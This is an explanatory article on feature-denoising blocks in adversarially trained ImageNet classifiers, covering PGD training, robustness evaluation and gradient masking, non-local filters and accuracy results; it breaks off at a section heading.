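# Feature-denoising blocks in adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

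## What is adversarial training, and how is robustness measured on ImageNet?

A feature-denoising block is a small filtering layer meant to make an image-recognition network harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the block and combined it with adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures instead of ordinary ones. On ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, the paper reported a gain of about three percentage points over adversarial training alone. Researchers have used several attacks and scores, and the choice of each can easily create or erase a gap of that size.

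### Adversarial examples and the limit ε

An image classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class from an image's pixel values and picks the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but that the classifier gets wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) notes that classifiers fail on adversarial images far more often than on noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change. It also describes transfer, in which an image built to fool one network often fools another that the attacker cannot access.

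Most work on ImageNet limits the change to any single pixel value. This L∞ limit, ε, is counted in levels on the 0–255 scale. With ε = 16, a value of 120 may move anywhere between 104 and 136, and every pixel may change by the full amount at once. Some authors write the same limit as 16/255.

The two most important limits here are ε = 4 and ε = 16, and they make for very different tests. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) found that attacks at ε = 16 changed images in ways a person can plainly see. In a photograph of a bobsled, the attack had removed the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. They suspect that 16 is too large for a test in which the changes are supposed to be invisible.

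### ImageNet and the residual network

These studies use a version of ImageNet with about 1.28 million training images in 1000 classes. Researchers usually measure accuracy on a separate set of 50,000 validation images, or on a sample of them when the attack takes a lot of compute.

Most of the classifiers are residual networks (ResNets). Each layer produces a feature map, a grid of activations with one vector of channel values at each position. Small groups of layers form residual blocks, each of which computes a correction F(x) to its input x and outputs x + F(x). The path that carries x through unchanged is called the skip connection.

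After an opening convolution and a pooling step, the blocks form four stages, called res2, res3, res4 and res5. Each stage after the first halves the grid's height and width and doubles the number of channels. For a 224×224-pixel image, the 152-layer ResNet-152 goes from a 56×56 grid with 256 channels in res2 to a 7×7 grid with 2048 channels in res5. The network then averages the last feature map over its positions, and a final layer turns the result into 1000 logits.

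### The training objective and the PGD step

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network gives the true class y of image x a lower probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the limit:

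$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The maximum over the perturbation δ is the attacker's problem, and the minimum over θ is the trainer's. If the loss under the worst perturbation were small enough for every image, no permitted change could fool the network. The catch is that nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

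$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The attacker feeds the current image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the gradient's sign and moves every value by α levels in that direction. The projection Π then brings any value that differs from the original image by more than ε back within that limit. To target a particular wrong class, the attacker replaces y with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for that class. PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, and PGD-n means PGD with n steps.

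Adversarial training runs this attack on every batch of images against the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters once, in the ordinary way, on the perturbed images. Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass, so the 30 steps that Xie and colleagues used multiply the computation roughly thirtyfold.

Training on one-step attacks takes less computation than training on iterative attacks, but it has a poor record. When Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network this way, its accuracy against a one-step attack at ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. Against an iterative attack, its accuracy was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network with no adversarial training.

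To test whether PGD is a good enough stand-in for the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs), each with ten classes, and may not carry over to ImageNet.

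### What the attacker knows, and what counts as a hit

A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can therefore compute gradients through it, while a black-box attacker has neither. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) defines the black-box case strictly. The attacker cannot even query the network, and so must build images on another network and hope that they also fool the target. Other definitions allow queries. The 2018 competition won by an entry based on denoising blocks was a black-box test. White-box robustness is the stronger claim, because a white-box attacker can also use any black-box method.

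The choice of goal matters even more on ImageNet. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer, while a random-target attack must produce a specific wrong class chosen at random beforehand. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) preferred random targets for judging attacks on ImageNet, arguing that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. They added that showing robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender. Kannan and colleagues nonetheless cited this preference when they evaluated a defence with targeted attacks only, and Xie and colleagues followed the same protocol.

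Choosing the attacker's target class at random makes the test much milder on ImageNet, which has 1000 classes. An untargeted attacker can take whichever of the 999 wrong classes is easiest to reach, and most photographs have one close by, such as another breed of dog or a similar vehicle. If an image has five such classes, a random draw picks one of them about once in 200 times. Otherwise the attacker must make the classifier label a dog as something unrelated, such as a space heater.

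Xie and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks kept 39.2% accuracy at ε = 16 under 2000 steps of random-target PGD. Qin and colleagues measured 6.3% on the published version of this network with an untargeted attack. They also used a different loss, 20 random restarts and only the first 1000 test images, so targeting may not explain the whole gap. But with the same optimizer and restarts, their random-target attack produced the chosen class on only 40% of images.

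That last figure is an attack success rate, which is different from robust accuracy. Under a random-target attack, robust accuracy is the share of images for which the network outputs the true class, and the success rate is the share for which it outputs the attacker's class. The two need not add up to 100%, because the network can also output a third class.

A low attack success rate can therefore make a network seem much more robust than it is. For a plain adversarially trained ResNet-152 at ε = 4, Qin and colleagues report a random-target success rate of 0.5%, but the network misclassified 30.8% of unmodified images, and its accuracy under the untargeted attack was 39.7%. Xie and colleagues report accuracy under random-target attack, so their figures cannot be compared with either success rates or untargeted accuracy.

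### Gradient masking and stronger attacks

All of these scores are upper bounds, because a better attack may still find an adversarial image within the same limit. A network with gradient masking appears robust because its gradients are of little use to the attacker, although adversarial images exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one in part. The other two were forms of adversarial training.

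Gradient masking can happen unintentionally. Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only one or two PGD steps per update and obtained a jagged loss surface, on which the local gradient is a poor guide to where the loss is high. These networks classified about 84% of unmodified images correctly but none under a strong attack. With four steps per update, the surface became much smoother, and accuracy under the same attack was 45.9%. A new layer in the architecture might also mask gradients, since the attacker's gradients have to pass through it.

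Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient methods miss, raising ε does not raise the attacker's success rate, or an attack with no limit on ε sometimes fails. Passing these checks does not prove that masking is absent, so evaluators also vary the attack itself.

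The obvious variation is to run more steps, which gives PGD time to work its way across an uneven surface. More steps do not cure every problem, however. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations, so that the step count alone is a misleading measure of strength. They also found fault with the usual cross-entropy loss. Its gradient with respect to the image is

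$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

where z<sub>i</sub> is the logit of class i and p<sub>i</sub> its probability. When the network is almost certain of the true class, p<sub>y</sub> is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and the whole expression vanishes. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant brings this about without changing a single decision.

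Croce and Hein propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the gap between the true class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. In their tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.7% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but 41.2% when it used a targeted version of the new loss.

They packaged these ideas as AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks with fixed settings:

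- A PGD variant that uses cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and resuming from the best point so far.
- The same variant with the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that sees only the network's output scores and uses no gradients, so masking cannot mislead it.

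An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Two of the attacks are targeted, but they are stronger than attacks with random targets because they aim for the nearest classes.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on 49 deterministic networks from published work. Accuracy was below the published figure for all but one network, and more than ten points below it for 13. Their one ImageNet network at ε = 4 fell from a reported 33.4% to 27.6%, on a sample of 1000 images. They propose AutoAttack as a minimum test. It has since become commonly used, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard with AutoAttack results for more than 120 defence models.

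### Adversarial logit pairing

AutoAttack did not exist in 2018, and the best published result on ImageNet at the time had been tested much less thoroughly. It came from adversarial logit pairing, in which Kannan and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that grows with the distance between a network's logits for a clean image and for its adversarial version. With an Inception-v3 network at ε = 16, they reported 27.9% accuracy under targeted white-box attacks of at most ten steps. Without the penalty, their adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images reached 3.9%.

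*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) tested the model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100 cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1000 steps and random targets, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of images to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In some plots, the loss around a test image was bumpier than for an ordinary network and was pushed down close to the original image. This looks like gradient masking, which made the attack need more steps but did not stop it, and which a ten-step test would miss.

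The refutation may not apply to the published figures, because Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that those figures came from different, unreleased models. In their code repository, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, Engstrom and colleagues identify the model they attacked as a ResNet-v2-50, not an Inception-v3, and the dataset as ImageNet at 64×64 pixels. Mosbach and colleagues (2018) were later less critical of the method in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, concluding that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness on top of adversarial training, though much less than its inventors had claimed.

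When Xie and colleagues published in December 2018, they still treated 27.9% as the previous best, though they acknowledged that the figure was disputed. They ran their own random-target attacks for up to 2000 steps.

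## How does a feature-denoising block work?

### Noise in the feature maps

The limit ε constrains only pixel values, so activations inside the network can change as much as the weights allow. Xie and colleagues designed their block after examining these changes. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images and attacked a photograph of a digital clock with PGD at ε = 16, which made the network label it a space heater. They then compared one res3 feature map for the clean and adversarial images. The strong activations for the clean image lay mostly on the parts that matter for recognition, while the adversarial image also produced activations across irrelevant regions. Other images showed the same pattern, and Xie and colleagues call these stray activations feature noise.

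Small changes to an image can disturb a network's features partly because each filter adds many values together. A filter in the first layer of a ResNet takes a weighted sum over a 7×7 patch in three colours, or 147 values. Suppose every weight has size w. If each value randomly rises or falls by ε, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 12wε, because the square root of 147 is about 12. An attacker who matches each change to the sign of its weight moves the sum by the full 147wε. No single perturbation can match every filter at once, but later layers take further sums of these sums. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which the disturbance grew gradually from layer to layer. They argue that by the later layers, the false activations can overwhelm the true ones and change the network's prediction.

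The evidence for feature noise is a handful of pictures. Xie and colleagues found the noise easy to see but hard to measure, especially when comparing networks that differ in architecture or training. Adding a block and retraining tends to change the size and distribution of all the features, which leaves no common scale for comparison. They therefore give no figure for how much noise an attack adds. Even so, they write that feature noise appears only when a network classifies adversarial images, and Facebook AI's plain-language summary of the work, *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness*, repeats the claim. The pictures are a reasonable motive for the design, but they don't show whether the finished block works by removing noise.

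### The parts of the block

A denoising block takes in a feature map x and returns a feature map z of the same size. First, a filter computes a smoothed map y. A 1×1 convolution then multiplies the vector of channel values at each position by a learned matrix W, the same one everywhere, which mixes channels but not positions. Finally, a skip connection adds the original map:

$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

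where i runs over the positions of the grid. Xie and colleagues call the filter alone the denoising operation and the whole unit the denoising block.

In their account, only the filter removes noise. Because any filter that suppresses noise can also suppress signal, the skip connection keeps the original features available, and the 1×1 convolution, W, sets how much of the filtered map to add to them. Accuracy fell without the convolution, and the network did not train at all without the skip connection.

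The skip connection also carries the noise in x past the filter unchanged, so the block cannot simply replace a noisy map with a clean one. It can make the signal larger relative to the noise by adding a cleaner map, or cancel some of the noise by subtraction where W has negative entries.

The released code contains a step that the formula omits. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) include a lightly edited copy of that code in *Feature Space Attack*, a repository for a different attack, and in that copy batch normalization follows the 1×1 convolution. Batch normalization standardizes each channel over a batch of images and then multiplies it by a learned scale. The scale starts at zero, so at the start of training Wy contributes nothing and the block outputs x unchanged.

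Training adjusts the block's weights together with the rest of the network's, using adversarial images. Xie and colleagues consider this joint training important because the noise varies. An attacker tailors it to the image and the network, and any change in an early layer alters the noise that later blocks receive.

### From non-local means to self-attention

The best-performing filter comes from photograph restoration. If many pixels show the same grey value plus independent random noise, their average keeps the value while the noise shrinks. The difficulty lies in choosing which pixels to average. Averaging over neighbours blurs edges, since the pixels on the two sides of an edge should not mix. Buades, Coll and Morel (2005), in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, proposed averaging over pixels that look alike, wherever in the image they are:

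$$NL[v](i) = \sum_j w(i,j)\, v(j), \qquad w(i,j) = \frac{1}{Z(i)}\, e^{-\|v(N_i) - v(N_j)\|^2 / h^2}$$

Here v(j) is the grey value of pixel j, and v(N<sub>i</sub>) stands for the grey values in a small square patch around pixel i. The distance between two patches counts differences near their centres more heavily. h controls how quickly the weight falls as this distance grows, and Z(i) makes the weights sum to 1. Two pixels with the same grey value but different surroundings get almost no weight in each other's average.

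Comparing patches makes the method resistant to noise. Independent noise with variance σ² adds the same 2σ² to the expected squared distance between any two patches, so on average it does not change which patches are most alike. In their experiments, Buades and colleagues used 7×7 patches and searched only a 21×21 window around each pixel to save computation. On a standard test portrait with added noise, their method had a mean squared error of 68, compared with 110 to 129 for four local filters.

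That argument assumes the noise is independent of the image. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image and the network's gradients, so the guarantee does not carry over to feature noise. Xie and colleagues use the same formula and rely on adversarial training to make the filter useful.

They were not the first to put non-local means inside a network. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, did so mainly for video classification, and for a different purpose: to let distant positions influence each other directly, for instance to relate a ball in one frame to the same ball several frames later. Their general form is

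$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_j f(x_i, x_j)\, g(x_j)$$

where f measures how closely two positions are related and g(x<sub>j</sub>) = W<sub>g</sub>x<sub>j</sub> is a learned transformation of the features, known as a value embedding. The function f compares the feature vectors at two single positions instead of two patches. This is less of a departure than it seems, because a feature vector inside the network already depends on a whole patch of the photograph.

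In one version of f, Wang and colleagues used the exponential of a dot product between two learned transformations of the features. Dividing by the sum over all j then turns the weights into a softmax, a set of positive numbers that add up to 1. This is the same calculation as self-attention, which researchers had introduced shortly before for machine translation. *Expectation-Maximization Attention Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) also treats the two as functionally the same.

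Wang and colleagues tested four functions for f on Kinetics, a collection of video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. Adding a single non-local block raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.8% to between 72.5% and 72.9%, depending on the function. The softmax did not seem to be what helped, and they concluded that connecting all positions mattered more than the exact weighting.

Xie and colleagues kept the weighted sum over all positions but dropped the value embedding g, which would have made each channel of y a mixture of the channels of x. Their filter averages the features x<sub>j</sub> directly, so each channel of y corresponds to the same channel of x, and y can be treated as a smoothed version of x.

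Taken over the whole block, this difference is small. Averaging and multiplying by a matrix are both linear, so their order does not matter:

$$W \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j = \sum_j w_{ij}\, (W x_j)$$

The 1×1 convolution after the filter therefore serves the same purpose as a value embedding before it. In Wang and colleagues' block, W<sub>g</sub> halves the number of channels before the average, and a second matrix restores it afterward. Xie and colleagues use one full-sized matrix, which has as many weights as those two combined.

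### The four filters

Xie and colleagues tested four denoising operations. For non-local means, the formula is

$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

where 𝓛 contains all positions in the feature map. They used two versions of f.

The Gaussian, or softmax, version is

$$f(x_i, x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^\top \phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j)$$

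The embeddings θ and φ are two further learned 1×1 convolutions, and d is the number of channels. In the released code, each embedding has half as many channels as x, and d is that smaller number. The output y<sub>i</sub> is a weighted average whose weights are positive and sum to 1. Xie and colleagues found the embeddings essential in this version.

The dot-product version is simpler:

$$f(x_i, x_j) = x_i^\top x_j, \qquad Z_i = N$$

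where N is the number of positions. It worked without embeddings. Its weights need not sum to 1, so y<sub>i</sub> can come out much larger or smaller than the features that went into it. They are at least never negative here, because each residual block in front of a denoising block ends by setting negative activations to zero.

The bilateral filter uses the same formula and the same two choices of f, but sums only over a small neighbourhood Ω(i), in these experiments the 3×3 square of positions around i:

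$$y_i = \frac{1}{Z_i} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

The bilateral filter used in photograph restoration also reduces a pixel's weight gradually with distance. Buades and colleagues compared it with an older filter whose neighbourhood has a sharp boundary, like the one in the denoising block, and saw no difference in practice.

The mean filter gives all nine positions equal weight, whatever they contain:

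$$y_i = \frac{1}{|\Omega(i)|} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} x_j$$

The median filter sorts the nine values instead of averaging them, separately in each channel c:

$$y_{i,c} = \mathrm{median}\{x_{j,c} : j \in \Omega(i)\}$$

Extreme values have little effect on a median, so median filtering works well for removing isolated specks from photographs. It had rarely been used inside deep networks, and Xie and colleagues call training such networks an open problem.

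The mean, median and dot-product filters have no learned weights, so a block that uses one of them has exactly as many parameters as the null block, which keeps only the 1×1 convolution and the skip connection. The null block therefore fully controls for the extra parameters in those versions. It is a weaker control for the Gaussian versions, including the best-performing one, the Gaussian non-local block, because their filters contain learned embeddings that add parameters.

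### A worked example

For example, a feature map might have three positions and two channels. The first two positions have the same features, x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub> = (2, 0), and the third has x<sub>3</sub> = (0, 1), an isolated activation in the second channel. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that both embeddings leave the features unchanged, so d = 2, and that all three positions belong to one neighbourhood.

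In the dot-product version, x<sub>1</sub> has a similarity of 2 × 2 = 4 to itself and to x<sub>2</sub>, and 0 to x<sub>3</sub>, so y<sub>1</sub> = (4 × (2, 0) + 4 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 1))/3 = (5.33, 0). x<sub>3</sub> has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0 to the other two, so y<sub>3</sub> = (0, 1)/3 = (0, 0.33).

The softmax version divides the same similarities by √2 and takes exponentials. For x<sub>1</sub>, this gives 16.9, 16.9 and 1, which normalize to weights of about 0.486, 0.486 and 0.029. For x<sub>3</sub>, it gives 1, 1 and 2.03, which normalize to about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50.

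| Filter | Positions 1 and 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (input) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Non-local, dot product | (5.33, 0) | (0, 0.33) |
| Non-local, softmax | (1.94, 0.03) | (0.99, 0.50) |
| Mean | (1.33, 0.33) | (1.33, 0.33) |
| Median | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

The dot product cuts the isolated activation to a third and strengthens the repeated one, without moving anything between positions. The softmax halves the isolated activation and fills the third position with features from the other two, which it leaves almost unchanged. The mean filter spreads the isolated activation thinly over the whole map and also weakens the repeated one. The median removes the isolated activation and replaces the third position's features with those of the majority.

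None of these formulas distinguishes noise from signal. Every filter in the table would weaken the single activation in the second channel even if it were the only trace of a small object. If an attack produced the same false activation at many positions, the dot product would strengthen it.

The dot-product version's output also depends heavily on activation size, so an isolated activation survives the filter if it is strong enough. If a channel has activations of size a at k of N positions and is zero elsewhere, and no other channel is active at those k positions, the filter returns ka³/N at each of them. On the 28×28 grid of res3, an activation of size 1 at 100 positions comes out as 0.13, while a single spike of size 5 comes out as 0.16.

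Rearranging the sum shows what this version does to the channels:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j (x_i^\top x_j)\, x_j = \Big(\frac{1}{N} \sum_j x_j x_j^\top \Big)\, x_i$$

The matrix in brackets has one entry for each pair of channels, and the entry is large when both channels are strongly active at the same positions. The filter multiplies the features at every position by this same matrix. In the example, it multiplies the first channel by 2.67 and the second by 0.33. In a real feature map, it would also raise channels that tend to be active alongside those already active at a position.

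On a large grid, however, the softmax version can nearly erase an isolated activation. With 784 positions instead of three, and features of (2, 0) everywhere else, the isolated activation would have a weight of only about 0.3% in its own average. Learned embeddings can stretch or shrink the similarities to control how selective the average is, which may be why the Gaussian version needs them.

These figures describe the filter alone, before the skip connection adds the input back. If W left the features unchanged, the whole dot-product block would output (7.33, 0) at the first two positions and (0, 1.33) at the third. The isolated activation would be larger than before, but it would drop from half the size of the repeated one to less than a fifth.

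### Placement and cost

By default, Xie and colleagues add four denoising blocks to a network, one after the last residual block of each stage from res2 to res5. The filters therefore work on both fine grids with few channels and coarse grids with many. The table below lists the sizes for a 224×224 image. The fourth column gives the number of values f(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) that non-local means computes for one image, and the last gives the number of learned weights in W.

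| Stage | Grid | Channels | Pairwise values | Weights in the 1×1 convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| res2 | 56×56 | 256 | 9,834,496 | 65,536 |
| res3 | 28×28 | 512 | 614,656 | 262,144 |
| res4 | 14×14 | 1024 | 38,416 | 1,048,576 |
| res5 | 7×7 | 2048 | 2,401 | 4,194,304 |

The number of pairwise values in a block is the square of its number of positions, so res2, the first of the four stages, accounts for about 94% of them. Most of the weights are in the last stage, res5, because their number grows as the square of the number of channels. Res5 holds three quarters of the total of about 5.6 million. In the Gaussian version, the two half-sized embeddings together add the same number of weights again, for a total of about 11 million across the four blocks.

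At four bytes per value, the pairwise values at res2 take up about 39 megabytes for one image, or nearly 1.3 gigabytes for the 32 images that Xie and colleagues processed on each graphics processor. The Gaussian filter needs about 3.8 billion multiplications per image at res2 to compute the similarities and weighted sums, compared with about 7 million at res5. The 1×1 convolution needs about 206 million at every stage. Adversarial training repeats this computation, along with its backward pass, at each of the 30 attack steps.

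*Expectation-Maximization Attention Networks for Semantic Segmentation* lists heavy computation and memory use among the drawbacks of non-local layers. It also argues that comparing every position with every other is partly redundant, because the feature vectors vary in far fewer ways than there are positions. Wang and colleagues consider the pairwise step to take little computation on coarse 14×14 and 7×7 grids, but the grid at res2 is much finer.

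The four positions may not be equally useful. When Wang and colleagues added a single block to their video network, it improved accuracy about equally at res2, res3 and res4, and slightly less at res5. They suggest that res5's 7×7 grid may be too coarse to provide precise spatial information. However, they tested on ordinary videos, and Xie and colleagues report no comparison of single positions under attack.

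The dot-product version without embeddings can avoid most of the memory use because the rearrangement above lets it work with a matrix of channel pairs instead of position pairs. At res2, this means 65,536 values instead of 9.8 million. The released code chooses whichever matrix is smaller, which is the channel matrix at res2 and res3 and the position matrix at res4 and res5. The softmax version can't use the channel matrix because it must take the exponential of every pairwise similarity before summing.

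Xie and colleagues also built a ResNet-152 with a Gaussian non-local block after each of its 50 residual blocks. Without subsampling, these non-local blocks would compute about 36 million pairwise values per image. To make training feasible, they adopted a subsampling step from Wang and colleagues. It applies 2×2 max pooling to the features x<sub>j</sub> that enter the average, keeping the largest value of each channel in every 2×2 square. The features x<sub>i</sub> stay at full resolution, so the output keeps its full size, but each position is compared with a quarter as many others. This reduces the total to about 9 million pairwise values, slightly less than the 10.5 million for the default four blocks without subsampling.

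Subsampling does not reduce the number of parameters. The fifty 1×1 convolutions have about 53 million weights, and half-sized embeddings would add another 53 million. The 2018 competition entry used a ResNeXt-101, a ResNet variant that splits its convolutions into parallel groups, also with a denoising block after every residual block. In the released code, these denoising blocks use the dot product without embeddings, so they need no embedding weights and avoid the large matrix at res2.

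## How were the first networks trained, and what did the blocks add under white-box attack?

### The training recipe

Xie and colleagues used the same training for networks with and without denoising blocks. The training attack was random-target PGD with ε = 16, a step size of 1 and 30 steps. In 20% of batches the attack started from the unmodified images, and in the other 80% from random points within ε of them. Thirty steps of size 1 can move a pixel value by 30 levels, so a value that starts at one edge of the 32-level permitted range can nearly reach the other.

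The network then trained only on the adversarial images. Kannan and colleagues had instead mixed clean and adversarial images, and wrote that this performed better than minimizing the worst-case loss alone.

Training also used label smoothing of 0.1, which lowers the target probability for the true class from 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the classes. This discourages extreme confidence. Label smoothing alone does little to protect against an attack. When Kannan and colleagues tried it on a ResNet-101 as an alternative to their method, the network kept only 1.6% accuracy under PGD.

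Training lasted 110 epochs, or passes through the 1.28 million training images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, fell by a factor of ten at epochs 35, 70 and 95. Each batch held 4096 images, 32 on each of 128 graphics processors, so the run took about 34,000 updates. Counting the attack steps, each image went forward and backward through the network about 3,400 times.

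Adversarial training on Nvidia V100 processors took about 38 hours for the plain ResNet-101 and 52 hours for the plain ResNet-152, or roughly 6,700 processor-hours for the larger network. Xie and colleagues give no training times for the networks with denoising blocks. They also report no repeated runs of adversarial training, perhaps because each run takes so much computing time.

### Accuracy with and without the blocks

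The best network was a ResNet-152 with four Gaussian non-local blocks. Xie and colleagues tested it on all 50,000 validation images with random-target PGD at ε = 16. The attacker could compute gradients through the whole network, including the blocks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| PGD steps | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 with four blocks | Gain from the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
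| None (clean images) | – | 62.3 | 65.3 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 43.2 | 46.1 | 49.9 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 47.9 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 41.7 | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| 2000 | 35.8 | 39.2 | 42.6 | 3.4 |

The blocks raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.1 points at every attack length. Adding 51 layers, by going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152, brought a similar gain of 2.7 to 3.4 points.

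The ten-step attack is weak partly because its step size of 1.6 lets it move a pixel value by at most 16 levels, half the width of the permitted range. If a value starts at one edge of that range, the attack can move it no further than its original level. With a step size of 1 and many more steps, the attack can reach every point within the limit, and it lowers accuracy by another 13 points. Most of that drop comes within the first hundred steps, and Xie and colleagues found little further drop between 1000 and 2000 steps.

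The blocks raised clean accuracy from 62.32% to 65.30% (first row of the table), almost as much as they raised accuracy under attack. The 2000-step attack lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount in both networks, 23.1 points without the blocks and 22.7 points with them. The network with blocks kept a slightly larger share of its clean accuracy under this attack, 65.2% compared with 62.9% for the plain network.

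The gain from the blocks is not concentrated on adversarial images, although one would expect it to be if the blocks worked only by removing the noise that such images cause. This result does not rule out that explanation, because a block that suppressed noise during training could also leave the network with better weights for clean images.

### The jump from 27.9% to 55.7%

Xie and colleagues compare their 55.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack with the 27.9% that adversarial logit pairing had reached. The plain ResNet-152, without denoising blocks, had already reached 52.5%, so 24.6 points of the 27.8-point improvement came without the blocks and 3.2, or about a ninth, came with them. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing whole systems, which differ in architecture and implementation. Facebook AI used the same two accuracy figures in its announcement to convey the increase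 in performance, though it also credited the large-scale training system.

Some of the 24.6-point gap may come from differences in testing. The 27.9% is the lowest accuracy Kannan and colleagues found across eight kinds of attack, for which they varied the step size and other settings. The 52.5% is the accuracy under a single attack.

Xie and Yuille, two of the block's inventors, later retrained logit pairing in their own code. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019), they first followed the published settings with a ResNet-101 and measured 38.1% accuracy under PGD-10. Kannan and colleagues had reported 30.2% for that architecture. Xie and Yuille suggest that different attack settings explain the eight-point difference, but they could not reproduce the original attack suite from its description.

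They then changed one setting at a time until the procedure matched the 2018 recipe. New settings for the learning rate, optimizer, starting points, number of processors and network depth together raised accuracy under PGD-10 to 47.3%, but accuracy under PGD-2000 never exceeded 3.3%. Finally, they trained against 30 attack steps instead of 10, which raised PGD-2000 accuracy to 23.0% and PGD-10 accuracy by only 1.5 points.

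The remaining difference came mostly from the clean images in the training batches, as the ResNet-152 results below show. The last row is the original network with blocks, and the other rows come from Xie and Yuille.

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit pairing, clean and adversarial images, 10 attack steps | 74.9 | 47.3 | 3.3 |
| Logit pairing, clean and adversarial images, 30 attack steps | 73.5 | 48.8 | 23.0 |
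| Clean and adversarial images, 30 attack steps | 78.0 | 56.2 | 20.9 |
| Adversarial images only, 30 attack steps | 62.3 | 52.5 | 39.2 |
| Adversarial images only, 30 attack steps, four denoising blocks | 65.3 | 55.7 | 42.6 |

Removing the clean images from training raised accuracy under PGD-2000 by 18.3 points, more than five times the gain from the blocks. The cause seems to be batch normalization, which has to standardize two kinds of image at once when clean and adversarial images are mixed. Under PGD-10, removing the clean images lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. This may be why Kannan and colleagues, whose attacks on ImageNet had at most ten steps, preferred the mixture.

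The third row also shows that the headline figure, the 55.7% that the best network with blocks scored under PGD-10, is poor evidence of robustness by itself. A network without denoising blocks scored slightly higher under PGD-10, at 56.2%, but was less than half as accurate under PGD-2000. The comparison at 2000 steps, 42.6% against 39.2%, is much more informative.

The length of the training attack matters less when the batches contain only adversarial images. When Xie and Yuille cut the attack from 30 steps to 5, accuracy under PGD-2000 fell from 39.2% to 35.9%, a loss about as large as the gain from the blocks. The shorter attack needs roughly a fifth of the computation.

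### Filters and controls

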